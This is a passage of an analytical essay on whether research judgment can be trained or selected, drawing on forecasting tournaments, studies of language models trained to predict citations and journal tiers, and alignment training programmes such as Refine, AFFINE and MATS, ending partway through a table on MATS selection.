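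The figure for professions would discourage anyone who wants to train research leads, but it is based on only seven results from 321 people. The correlation was 0.05, with a margin of error of roughly ±0.2, so practice might explain as much as 6% of the differences.

The percentages describe differences between people, as heritability does, and can't show how much a person would gain from practising more. A low percentage therefore wouldn't mean that practice is useless. If every surgeon in a study had trained for ten years, hours of training couldn't explain any of the differences between them, yet none of them could operate without that training.

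Part of the dispute is about how to measure hours of practice. Practice explained 5% of the differences in performance when people kept a log, but 20% when they recalled their practice in an interview. Successful people may remember practising more than they did. But measurement errors also hide real relationships, as Macnamara and colleagues acknowledge in *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports* (2016). A reanalysis that allowed for such errors found that practice explained about a third of the differences in performance in chess and music.

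What should count as deliberate practice is also debatable. Macnamara and colleagues included any activity they could interpret that way, so a defender of Ericsson could object that some of these activities were too loosely designed to qualify. The psychologist Robert Sternberg raised the opposite concern, that practice may partly be a sign of ability because people give up what they do badly. If so, even the 26% for games would include a selection effect.

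### An hour of training for forecasters

The Good Judgment Project tested both training and selection on the same task. It won a forecasting tournament among five university teams that a research agency of the US intelligence services ran from 2011 to 2015. Each year its volunteers could choose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date, and change their probabilities until the question closed.

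The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = sum over the possible outcomes of (probability given − result)²

Each outcome is coded as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't. Suppose Maya gives a 70% chance that a treaty will be signed, and so a 30% chance that it won't. If it is signed, she scores (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. If it isn't, she scores 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98. Lower is better, a perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. The project averaged the scores for every day a question was open, so being right early improved a forecaster's score.

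The project randomly assigned some volunteers to training that took less than an hour (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016, *Developing expert political judgment*). The training changed from year to year, but most versions taught them to start from how often similar events had happened before, average independent estimates, revise forecasts in proportion to new evidence and watch for common biases.

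| Year | Score without training | Score with training | Improvement | Approximate effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10–11% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% | 0.3 |

The effect sizes compare the gap in scores, adjusted for question difficulty, with the spread between forecasters. They are large for an hour's work, but the absolute gain is modest. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who always gave the correct answer a 54% probability would score 0.42, and one who always gave it 56% would score 0.39.

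This is some of the best evidence that people can learn to judge uncertain matters better, because forecasters were randomly assigned to training and their forecasts were scored against what happened. But Chang and colleagues counted only people who had answered more than 30 questions in a year, so if the training discouraged weaker forecasters from continuing, part of the gain would be a selection effect. Among newcomers, training improved scores by 10%, 3% and 7% in the second, third and fourth years, and none of these gains was statistically significant on its own. Among returning forecasters, who stayed in the group they had started in, the gains were 13% and 9% in the second and third years. Repeated training may have helped them, or more of the poor forecasters may have left the trained group.

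Experience alone did little to improve forecasts. In the second year, untrained people who had already forecast for a year scored the same as untrained newcomers (0.39), and in the third year they did slightly worse (0.36 against 0.33). They could see their scores and rankings, which is much better feedback than a researcher usually gets. The project moved its best forecasters into separate teams each year, but losing the top 2% would lower the average of those who remained by only about 0.05 standard deviations.

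People who revised their forecasts more often were more accurate, and Chang and colleagues attribute this to focused practice. But a revised forecast can use newer information, so it would tend to be more accurate even if the forecaster's judgment hadn't improved.

When trained forecasters recorded which principles they had used, those who had compared the event with similar past events were the most accurate. Considering the main political players and institutions made no clear difference. Forecasters may have used past events mainly on questions where good comparisons were easy to find, so this doesn't prove that the comparisons caused the accuracy. But it suggests that a research lead could try first asking how often similar projects have worked, and then considering what makes this one special.

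Cognitive ability also predicted accuracy in all four years. In the first year, the most able forecasters seemed to gain slightly less from training, but this difference didn't recur. So the trial provides little evidence that more able people benefit much more from the same training, at least when it lasts an hour.

### Picking the top 2%

The project's other method was selection. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes how the project put the best 2% of forecasters each year, whom it called superforecasters, together in elite teams. These teams did significantly better than every other group, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. Barbara Mellers, one of the project's leaders, told Knowledge at Wharton that this was "a huge booster" of accuracy.

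Some of the top 2% must have been lucky, so their results should have regressed toward the mean the following year. The expected decline depends on the correlation between a forecaster's accuracy in one year and the next, which AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* puts at 0.65. On a bell curve, the top 2% average 2.42 standard deviations above the mean. The next year they should average 0.65 × 2.42, or about 1.57.

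Mellers and colleagues found no such decline in either of the two years they studied. Commoncog's *How the Superforecasters Do It* reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status each year. If scores followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.65 from one year to the next, only about 27% of the top 2% would make the top 2% again. The correlation shows that much of the difference between forecasters was real, and the lack of decline suggests that something else was also helping the superforecasters.

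The elite teams are the most obvious explanation for the superforecasters' results. Members were more likely than other forecasters to share news and question one another, and being called superforecasters may have made them work harder. Mellers and colleagues conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". They credit the results to ability and thinking style, task-specific skills, motivation, and a better environment. But the project put everyone in the top 2% into an elite team, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed. If it had randomly assigned half of them to work alone, regression to the mean would have affected both halves equally, and the difference in their accuracy would have measured the effect of the team.

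*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants, suggests that selection and training both matter. The best forecasters were more open-minded, but they had also benefited from training and teams, and spent more time deliberating and updating their forecasts. A model combining these factors had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, and predicted it about as well as the previous year's results did.

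Selection gave organisations that need forecasts a larger advantage than training did. Even after the expected decline, the top 2% would be more than 1.5 standard deviations above average, while training added between 0.3 and 0.6. Atanasov (2023) argues that the skill of the people in a forecasting crowd may matter more than how their forecasts are collected and combined. But an hour of training can help everyone, whereas selection requires a year of scored questions and a large pool of candidates, most of whom are rejected.

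A funder choosing research leads rarely has anything like that record. A researcher might take up roughly seven problems in a decade. If the correlation of 0.65 comes from about 70 questions a year, the standard formula for shortening a test gives a correlation of only about 0.16 between one set of seven results and another. This assumes that research outcomes are as noisy as political ones, and they could be noisier. The forecasters also got answers within months and were given their questions, so even a superforecaster may have no particular talent for deciding what is worth asking.

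### Language models trained on citations

Language models allow a cleaner test of training than people do, because researchers can compare the same model before and after training, and no weak participants drop out. Two studies that first appeared in March 2026 used this advantage to test whether models can learn research taste from the scientific record.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built 720,341 pairs of papers, about 83% of them in physics. The papers in each pair came from the same subfield and period, and one had clearly more citations. A model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and chose the paper it predicted had more citations. It received a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one, and the training made the kinds of answer that earned rewards more likely.

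Each model saw every pair twice, once in each order, and got credit for a pair only if it chose correctly both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always choosing the first paper would score 0. On 1,000 new pairs, the best trained model improved from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4, a much more capable general model without this training, scored 81.6%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Evidently a model can learn much of this judgment from general training.

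The improvement extended to papers unlike those in the training set. On papers from 2025, after the training period, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1%. Training the same model only on computer science still improved its accuracy in physics, from 64.4% to 70.9%, and slightly in mathematics. The model also got better at choosing between papers linked to the same academic, so it is less likely to have just learned to recognise work from famous groups.

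Tong and colleagues then used a trained judge to teach another model to propose follow-up ideas. Its ideas beat those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. But three other language models, asked to predict citations, picked the winners, and nobody carried out the research. A model taught by an untrained judge still won 73.0% of the time, so learning from citations accounted for only a small part of the improvement. Because the study included no human judges, it can't show whether the models had better taste than scientists.

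### Language models against journal editors

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, did make that comparison. They turned published articles into short pitches containing only the research question and the theory behind it, without the methods, results or names. Judges then had to say which of four journal tiers each article had appeared in. The management research test had 120 pitches, 30 from each tier, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

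| Judges of management research | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Eleven leading general models, average | 31.1% |
| 174 junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
| 174 junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Best model trained on journal decisions | 59.2% |

The winning model was a small one trained on 4,479 pitches, each labelled with its journal's tier. Across eight social sciences, the best trained model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

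The table makes the general models look worse than they were. When Gong and colleagues asked a few of them to choose the better of two pitches, the models were right 74% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They could often rank ideas but misplaced the boundaries between tiers, and six of the eleven never used the lowest tier. Training on journal decisions raised one model's accuracy on pairs from 76.0% to 84.3%, a much smaller improvement than the table shows.

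The editors probably had a similar difficulty. They agreed on the exact tier hardly more often than chance, but agreed moderately on which pitches were better. They also had no practice at the task, while the model had seen thousands of labelled examples. A fairer contest would let the editors study a few hundred pitches and their tiers first. About three editors rated each pitch, and their majority vote covers only the 89 pitches that didn't end in a tie.

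Career stage, familiarity with the topic and confidence did not predict which editors would be accurate, and panels of junior researchers did as well as same-sized panels of editors. This seems to be evidence against the idea that experience improves taste. But the pitches left out methods and results, which editors normally read, and their experience may help them most in judging those.

What the models learned was also partly specific to their field. Those trained on management scored between 32% and 38% on average in the other seven fields. This fits Nanda's warning that taste often carries over poorly, though the models in Tong and colleagues' study did better outside the field they had learned from. Some of the learning also depended on wording. When the researchers cut the pitches to short statements, one small model's score fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, while a larger one's fell only from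 55.0% to 49.2%.

The two studies are good evidence that a learner can acquire some research judgment from records of past decisions, which weakens the view that taste can come only from rare talent or years of lab work. They don't show that a person could learn the same way, but the amount of material needn't be an obstacle. At ten examples a day, a person would need almost 200 years to get through Tong and colleagues' pairs, but only about fifteen months for the management examples.

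The more serious limitation is that the records are an imperfect measure of a research idea's value. A paper can attract citations because its topic is fashionable, and a journal may accept one because the results were good or the theory was familiar. Gong and colleagues warn that their models may have inherited a bias towards incremental work and dominant approaches. A research lead who followed such a model might choose problems that reviewers like and miss a neglected problem that matters more.

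A newer paper, *Merit or networks?* (2026), shows how easily that distinction can get lost. It uses a model trained on journal placements to help separate research quality from the influence of authors' connections. The paper acknowledges that this is partly circular, because the model learned quality from the journals' decisions. If well-connected economists tend to write about certain topics, for example, the model could count those topics as a sign of quality.

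The records also leave out most of what a research lead has to decide. Every example was a finished paper, so the records don't include abandoned projects or the reasons people dropped them. The models judged papers alone or in pairs, but a research agenda may be valuable because of what its first results make possible five years later.

### Exercises that give researchers faster feedback

Some researchers have tried to get around slow feedback without a model. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah suggests writing down a list of research ideas, asking a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discussing the ones on which mentor and student still disagree after some thought. Testing an idea properly often takes months, while a mentor can rate twenty in an afternoon. Olah accepts that each rating is worth less than a real result but expects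 the much larger number of ratings to make up for it.

Nanda recommends predicting a mentor's answer before asking the question. A student who can't decide between two experiments would write down which one they expect the mentor to choose and why, then ask. If the prediction is wrong, the student tries to find out what the mentor knew or noticed, and repeats the mentor's reasoning back until the mentor agrees that the student has understood it. This should teach more than taking the advice alone, because the student has to reveal a mistaken way of thinking before the mentor can correct it.

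Nobody has tested either exercise in a trial. Olah thinks exercises like his helped him and occasionally people he mentored, and Nanda also relies on his own experience. Forecasting research makes it plausible that a little structured practice could help, but forecasters learned from how events turned out, while these students would learn from another person's opinion. In Baig and colleagues' study, AI safety researchers barely agreed on which proposals were better, so a student could become very good at predicting one mentor's opinions without getting better at predicting what will work.

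Another of Olah's exercises avoids this problem. He suggests that researchers keep track of the ideas they don't pursue, and compare their expectations with the results when someone else tries them. An active researcher may have dozens of such ideas for every one they work on, so this could provide far more real outcomes than their own projects do. The results still take a while to arrive, and other people are more likely to publish the ideas that worked.

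The machine-learning researcher Christian Szegedy, whose reply Olah includes, doubts that mentors' ratings are a good guide. He says most of his research mistakes came from listening to mentors he respected, and most of his best work began with ideas everybody had called useless or uninteresting. Olah thinks there is a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since people who ignored good advice and failed are much less likely to be giving advice. Olah also suspects that many doctoral students would struggle to set their own agenda from the start, though others would thrive.

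## Programmes that tried to train people to set alignment agendas

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) gives 43 numbered points on why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Near the end, he says he has little hope of getting real alignment work from anyone who needed a persuasive argument to see the danger. He thinks the field needs people who notice lethal difficulties unprompted, but he writes of that ability, "I do not know how to train it into others."

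In alignment, a large part of research-leadership judgment is the ability to foresee an agenda's fatal flaw before a group has spent years on it. Three programmes have tried to teach this: John Wentworth's workshops, an incubator called Refine and a month-long seminar called AFFINE.

### Yudkowsky's argument and the replies

Yudkowsky guesses that the ability has something to do with "security mindset" (the habit of asking how a plan could go wrong), refusing to follow a script, and being able to work in a chaotic field. His main evidence that the ability is rare is that nobody else had written the list, even though he had been busy with other things for about five years and had tried hard to find a replacement for himself. He thinks that reading the list and agreeing with it proves nothing, because a core researcher would have to be able to write it from scratch.

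He is almost as pessimistic about selection. People who have proved themselves in fields with quick feedback may do much worse without it, and he thinks funders can't tell good alignment work from bad. He concedes that talented people in their twenties who are interested and well read are more likely to succeed than a random stranger. But he has more hope for promising large payments for good work after it appears than for trying to predict who might produce it. He doesn't claim that the ability is innate, only that no method he knows of teaches it and that almost nobody can spot it.

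Some people who replied to Yudkowsky disputed his inference that nobody else could have written the list because nobody else had. One commenter suggested that long-standing alignment researchers such as Paul Christiano and Nate Soares could have written such a list but thought they had better things to do. Evan Hubinger, another researcher, named five further dangers off the top of his head, and Yudkowsky answered that he had been trying to list more central ones. A different commenter doubted that Yudkowsky had worked everything out unaided, since this fits poorly with his earlier essays about how his thinking had changed. If he acquired the ability over years of being wrong, other people might acquire it too, even if no course can teach it.

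Yudkowsky then tested this in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* by asking readers to write down principles for a corrigible AI (one that lets people correct it and shut it down) before he published his own list. He didn't have much faith in the test, and said beforehand that he would fail many such tests himself if other people built them around whatever they found easy.

A reader produced 15 principles in about 40 minutes. A commenter called this the best list so far, while another objected that one principle, giving an AI the final goal of ceasing to exist, might lead it to destroy everything so that nobody could recreate it. Christiano expected the outcome to come down to taste, as he thought the dispute over the original list did. He still accepts, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, that powerful AI has a good chance of irreversibly disempowering humanity.

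The challenge couldn't have settled much, because it prompted people, and the disputed ability is noticing problems without a prompt. But it exposed a difficulty in teaching that ability, because a teacher needs to be able to tell whether a student is improving, and experienced researchers disagreed about what a good answer looked like. One of them warned newcomers that absorbing Yudkowsky's view of the problem would leave them more confused about it.

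### Wentworth's exercises

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher known mostly for theory, made the most detailed attempt to break the ability to set alignment agendas into skills that people can practise. In summer 2022 he taught trainees at MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established alignment researchers. He put them in teams of three, with a theorist, an experimentalist and a third person whose job was to draw out the theorist's half-formed ideas and write them up clearly.

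John Wentworth ran a second version of the programme online that autumn. It lasted six weeks, with four workshops a week, most about an hour long. A participant named Rohan recorded it day by day in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*.

In the "alignment game tree" exercise, two or three people work in a shared document. One lists as many proposals for making AI safe as possible, and the others write how each would fail. The proposer then adds a patch, the critics explain how the patch would fail, and the exchange continues. The group tries to cover many proposals quickly, then looks for failures that recur across them. Wentworth thinks these are the problems worth working on, and that most newcomers waste years on easier ones. About 15 people built a single tree together in the summer, and many complained that it had become unmanageable.

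Another exercise trains people to keep a concrete example in mind. One person reads the abstract of a technical paper from an unfamiliar field, stopping after every sentence to describe a specific case of what it seems to be about, without looking anything up. A partner keeps complaining that the example is too vague, and in Wentworth's experience practically nobody complains enough.

In the "existing evidence" exercise, participants take an alignment proposal and look for the closest thing that already exists. For example, one proposal has AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Jury trials are fairly similar, and juries are far from perfect at finding the truth, which Wentworth counts against the proposal. Rohan liked the idea of the exercise but found that some proposals had no good analogy, and that a weak analogy taught him little.

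Two of the exercises have answers that anyone can check. In the first, Wentworth set up a toy-car track as a ramp on a table, and groups had to work out where to put a cup so that a metal ball released at the top would land in it. They could ask for any measurement, and the goal was to succeed in as few tries as possible, ideally one. In the second, people estimated how long a program would take to run, assuming a billion steps a second, and then ran it. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers takes about a billion multiplications, so the estimate would be about a second. A modern laptop finishes much sooner because it does many multiplications at once, and participants can see from the size of the error what their estimate left out.

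These two exercises give feedback within minutes, but they are very different from choosing a research problem. The exercises closest to setting an agenda depend on somebody's opinion for feedback. In the final week, participants wrote down the problems they considered most important in the field, planned how to work on them and presented their plans to Wentworth. Rohan thought most of the value of that session came from hearing interesting things from Wentworth, which people could also get by reading his writing.

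The case for the game tree rests partly on Christiano, who uses a similar method of proposing ideas and then trying to break them. According to Wentworth, Christiano spent years on dead ends, then adopted the method and within months reached a problem that Wentworth and another theorist had also reached by different routes. This is encouraging, but it is one very unusual researcher's history, told by someone who had already chosen the same problem. The three theorists could also have converged by reading one another's work.

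Wentworth's training took up three weeks of the three-month summer fellowship, and he thought he would need more like a year to produce researchers with skills like his own. He would have used the extra time for much more mathematics and science, and for having trainees try to solve famously hard problems outright, spending a month or more on each. He didn't know how often people should repeat the workshops, or whether the skills would last at all. Participants told him that doing each workshop once had been very useful.

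Even in the longer autumn version, Rohan and others couldn't get far with the main machine-learning experiment. The workshop on turning an intuition into a mathematical conjecture also went badly. According to a reply to Rohan's account, apparently from Wentworth, earlier groups had been selected differently and had needed different help. Many people in this group came up with a precise definition but never claimed that anything followed from it. An exercise that had suited one set of people failed with another, as one would expect if people differ in what they can learn from the same teaching.

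Rohan also learned that he preferred theory and writing to experiments. Learning this could be one of the more lasting benefits of such a course, though it would steer a person towards suitable work rather than improve their judgment.

### Refine's search for new agendas

Wentworth wanted to move trainees quickly towards the problems he thought mattered. Refine, a programme hosted by the London alignment company Conjecture from August to October 2022, aimed instead to create researchers with radically different agendas of their own. Adam Shimi, who designed and ran it, thought experience in alignment might even be a drawback if it came with fixed ideas about the problem.

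Conceptual alignment research tries to work out what the alignment problem is and how to approach it. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) argues that nearly every route into this research ran through a mentor with an established agenda. Students absorbed the mentor's view of the problem and then struggled to explore very different ones. Refine therefore gave its participants a generalist, Shimi, who would criticise any approach without steering them towards one of his own.

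This target was ambitious even by the standards of ordinary science. Xing and colleagues found that students who move very far from their adviser's topics tend to be cited less than those who move a moderate distance. A field with no adequate approach might still want more people to take that risk, but it should expect most of them to fail.

Shimi chose five people, looking first for resourcefulness, then for access to unusual ideas, and then for an understanding of alignment. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on what makes alignment hard to study. For the next ten weeks they developed ideas and discussed the assumptions and flaws of each idea with Shimi. They then either dropped the idea and wrote up what they had learned, or pursued the questions it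 had raised.

In *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi scored the programme against its stated goal:

| Participants | Situation at the end |
|---|---|
| 2 | Pursuing their own research ideas, which were not radically different from established approaches |
| 1 | Still developing a research idea |
| 1 | Had found a neglected opportunity to help build the field |
| 1 | Felt they needed more skills before working directly on alignment |

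He counted this as 0 out of 5 and announced that he had no plans for another cohort.

He says one reason was that the applicants were alike in many ways. He had advertised on websites and chat groups used by effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities that supply many alignment researchers, so linguists and sociologists were unlikely to apply.

He also thought he should have selected more strongly for four traits: wanting to start on conceptual alignment right away, coping with the emotional and financial strain of independent research, generating ideas, and changing course after mistakes. Most participants did well on these overall, but each was weak on at least one.

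The teaching had problems too. Sessions were mostly feedback on participants' proposals and discussion of two of Shimi's ideas about alignment. He later thought participants should have started with explicit exercises, a quick tour of current research and a determined effort to find flaws in existing views of the problem.

These remedies conflict. A linguist with no links to the field would probably bring more unusual ideas but would need longer to learn why the obvious ones fail. A tour of current research could easily pass on the assumptions that Refine was meant to keep out. Shimi might still be right about all of them, but he had no second cohort to test them on.

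He also came to doubt the programme's goal, because training people to find new directions leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation. He wanted to pursue his own ideas, and other programmes had started to fill the gap that Refine was meant to fill.

A commenter who had talked to Shimi about the programme thought he was judging it too harshly. They argued that even a programme that did everything right would rarely produce a new direction, and that success would usually mean a variation on an existing approach. Another commenter suggested asking established researchers whether participants seemed to be heading towards a promising direction.

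Conjecture had arranged something like this in advance. Five established researchers, including Wentworth and Hubinger, had agreed to assess the work of at least a few participants. Shimi reports that several researchers thought the participants had gained a deep understanding of the problem, and that some feedback was negative. He doesn't report separate verdicts on each participant's research.

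Three months is also very early to judge an agenda. *Refine*, an Alignment Forum page by Ruby and Bagiński, lists posts from the programme, such as Chin Ze Shen's on treating AI safety like an engineering safety problem and Paul Bricman's on testing alignment proposals against risk scenarios. Participants wrote about 25 posts in all, but we can't tell from that count whether anyone built on them.

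Some participants' later careers are easier to follow. In 2023 Tamsin Leake founded Orthogonal, a research group that has tried to define mathematically a goal that a very powerful AI could safely pursue. That year Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel helped start Timaeus, which uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks develop during training. Linda Linsefors has run AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers work on research projects, and mentored at AFFINE in 2026.

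At least two of the five therefore went on to help found research organisations, which looks much better than a score of zero. Whether either organisation's agenda is radically new is debatable, and Timaeus built on mathematics that others had developed. It is also unclear how much credit Refine deserves, since four of the five had been thinking seriously about alignment before they arrived.

### What 0 out of 5 can show

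Suppose each participant in a programme like Refine has the same chance, p, of leaving with a radically new agenda, and that one person's success doesn't affect another's. Then

chance that all five fail = (1 − p)^5

| True success rate | Chance that all five fail |
|---|---|
| 1% | 95% |
| 5% | 77% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 30% | 17% |
| 45% | 5% |

By the usual 95% standard, a result counts against a success rate only if that rate would produce it less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^5 equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%. Every success rate from zero up to about 45% is therefore compatible with what happened at Refine. (A stricter convention, which allows for surprises in both directions, puts the limit at 52%.)

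Shimi's models were researchers such as Christiano, Wentworth and Hubinger, and the field had very few like them. A programme that turned one participant in twenty into such a researcher would be excellent value for money, but 77% of its five-person cohorts would produce none. A funder who judged the programme by its first cohort would therefore usually cancel it by mistake.

The result is evidence against a high success rate. Complete failure is about 4.6 times as likely at a success rate of 5% as at 30%, so anyone who thought both rates equally plausible should now clearly favour the lower one. But it is only 1.3 times as likely if the programme never works as it is at 5%, which hardly helps with the decision a funder faces. Ruling out a 5% rate by the same standard would take 59 failures in a row, or about twelve cohorts.

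The true uncertainty is even greater because all five participants had the same mentor and curriculum. A flaw in either would have held all of them back, so their failures are weaker evidence than five independent ones would be. The result also depends on how success is defined. If we accept the commenter's view and count the two people who were pursuing their own ideas as successes, the success rate is 2 out of 5, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 85%.

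These figures don't compare the participants with people who didn't attend. If similar people had a 5% chance of developing a new agenda anyway and a programme doubled it to 10%, a trial would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Very few people in the world would qualify for such a trial.

### AFFINE and teaching by peers

AFFINE, the third attempt, shared Refine's interest in new ways of seeing the problem but not its hope of quick results. It took place at a chateau in Hostačov, in the Czech countryside, from 28 April to 28 May 2026. *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* describes the seminar's main purpose as giving promising newcomers a deep understanding of large parts of the problem.

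AFFINE's fundraising page, *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), budgeted about $180,000 for around 35 places, or a little over $5,000 each. The organisers wrote that the project would very likely "fail" if judged by whether it produced promising research during the programme. They hoped it would instead produce people who could think about the problem, explain it to governments or start organisations.

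Johannes Mayer, one of several researchers who commented on the plan before the seminar, thought the organisers had no model of how people become good at alignment research. He had tried to teach it himself, and his students had avoided the hard problems, either by working on something interesting but minor or by retreating into study. Learning linear algebra, he wrote, is difficult but the path is clear. He knew of only one person, Wentworth, who had seriously worked out such a model and tried to teach it on any scale, and he felt that even Wentworth had covered only a fraction of the necessary skills.

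Mateusz Bagiński, who created AFFINE, replied that the organisers would work hard to pass on these skills but didn't expect most people to acquire them. Participants would first need to know which lines of thought fail and why.

Richard Ngo objected to the organisers' plan to select team players who would want to save the world if they thought it was in danger. He thought that selecting team players was a bad way to find outstanding scientists, and that selecting people who wanted to save the world favoured motives that make people worse at open-ended theory. He would have prioritised clear thinking over technical skill. Another organiser replied that they meant to exclude only people who would block good conversation, and that a shared sense of urgency was important to the atmosphere. Mayer and Ngo both later became mentors at the seminar.

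Thirty people took part in AFFINE. According to *AFFINE a retrospective*, the organisers chose not to assign each participant to a single mentor, because good mentors are scarce and because they thought the arrangement discourages independence. Mentors still gave talks, ran workshops and advised people individually, but participants learned mostly from one another. They used an app to mark the topics they could explain and to find people who could explain the rest. A participant might teach a result the day after understanding it.

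The organisers struggled to convince participants that nobody was judging their output. Participants kept trying to work out what would impress the staff and produce that. Halfway through, the organisers called everyone together and told them to stop, because too much effort was going into visible results. They found it worked best to say plainly that participants were there for ambitious theory, not for anything they could finish in a month.

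Peer teaching is a sensible way to spread knowledge that some participants already have, but it is less clear that it improves judgment. Participants who explain an idea badly will hear about it at once, but if thirty newcomers agree on a bad research direction, they won't find out for years. The organisers now plan to give each participant a regular mentor for open-ended guidance, schedule fewer activities, and introduce the hardest problems earlier.

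A month after the seminar, participants rated how strongly they would recommend it at 9.1 out of 10 on average. They rated its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6 and its long-term effect on their productivity at 8. They were still in touch with an average of 7.3 other participants. The organisers warn against taking these numbers seriously. They most wanted participants to hold the whole problem in mind without worrying about output, and they believe they achieved this but acknowledge that they can't measure it.

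Refine's results are a good reason to share their caution. All five participants said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done, but its organiser counted no successes. Both could be accurate, since people can learn a lot and make friends without finding a new agenda. So AFFINE's ratings would probably look much the same whether or not anyone's judgment had improved.

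AFFINE has scheduled a second seminar for January, and its organisers plan to study Wentworth's programme before then. They also want to run a longer fellowship. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about seven years on alignment research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had urged funders to pay for one from the start. He thinks people need several years to learn how to approach the problem, and that much of what they gain in a month could be wasted without further support.

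### The part played by selection

Wentworth, Benson-Tilsen and the commenter on Refine all thought the programmes they discussed were too short. They could be right, because feedback on a choice of problem arrives slowly. But longer programmes usually also select more. AFFINE originally planned to offer a further eleven months to the ten most promising of about 35 participants. If the organisers' impressions after a month correlated 0.5 with research-leadership judgment, those ten would be about 0.6 standard deviations above the average participant before the extra eleven months began.

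None of the three programmes measured participants' judgment on arrival, and none has published a comparison with applicants it turned away, so even a success would not have shown whether selection or training was responsible. Refine's failure fits the view that judgment is a stable trait, if Shimi picked the wrong five people, but it also fits the view that judgment can be taught, if they needed years rather than twelve weeks. Shimi blamed both the selection and the teaching. His results do count against the idea that a few months of feedback will give most able and motivated people an agenda of their own.

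So many people applied to attend the AFFINE seminar at the chateau that the organisers added a remote version on the same dates (Bagiński and Roberts, *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*). The organisers could find out more about whether research-leadership judgment can be trained by asking both groups, and the applicants who joined neither, to write a page every year on which problem they would work on and why. Researchers who didn't know who had attended could then compare the pages with how valuable those problems turned out to be. The chateau group was probably stronger to begin with, so the most useful pages would be the ones people wrote before the seminar started. The organisers still have time to collect these for the January seminar.

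## How well the MATS fellowship can predict who will do well

None of the three programmes that tried to teach agenda-setting has published enough data to test whether it was possible to predict which participants would do well. MATS (now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), the fellowship where Wentworth first taught his exercises, has applications from thousands of people and mentors' ratings of several hundred. Fellows work full-time on a project with their mentor for ten to twelve weeks, and some stay on for several more months. According to MATS's *Summer 2026* page, that summer's tenth cohort was the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

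The most detailed evidence on how MATS chooses its fellows is an unsigned MATS selection analysis (2026), a set of web pages dated 10 May. Its author had access to anonymised application records and titled one part *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, so it evidently comes from someone working with MATS. But it isn't on the fellowship's website, and MATS doesn't seem to have announced it or commented on it. Several of its summaries don't match its tables, which are probably more reliable.

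### How MATS chose its fellows in summer 2026

About 2,200 people applied. A language model first removed the 10% or so who clearly fell short, then graded the others' materials. For the empirical track, by far the largest, MATS combined the grades into a composite score:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Applicants whose research experience had little to do with the projects they wanted to join lost up to 40% of their marks for research skills. Roughly the top 600 by composite score went on to the last stage, where mentors read the applications, held interviews and set tests. The analysis usually gives that figure, but *How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 804 people across all tracks. Mentors ranked 189 applicants as people they would like to work with. MATS offered places to 126 of them and put the other 63 on a waiting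 list.

Mentors looked for different strengths in applicants, so any single score has to be a compromise. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that interpretability mentors gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skills. Mentors working on AI control, which tries to keep AI systems safe even if they have bad goals, cared more about software engineering and soft skills.

### What predicted mentors' ratings

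During the programme, mentors rate fellows out of ten on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* averages the four ratings and tests how much of the variation in that average is explained by fellows' applications.

For the seventh cohort, the analysis lists five features: a coding score, level of education, and separate counts of the skills in which an applicant seemed familiar, practised and expert. For the eighth and ninth, it adds central reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation.

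A model with that many features will always explain something, even if the features are useless, because some will match the ratings by luck. With n fellows and m features, the usual adjustment is:

adjusted variance explained = 1 − (1 − variance explained) × (n − 1) / (n − m − 1)

For the eighth cohort this gives 1 − 0.661 × 66/57, or about 0.23.

| Cohort | Fellows | Features | Variance explained | Expected if every feature were useless | Adjusted |
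|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 8 | 67 | 9 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
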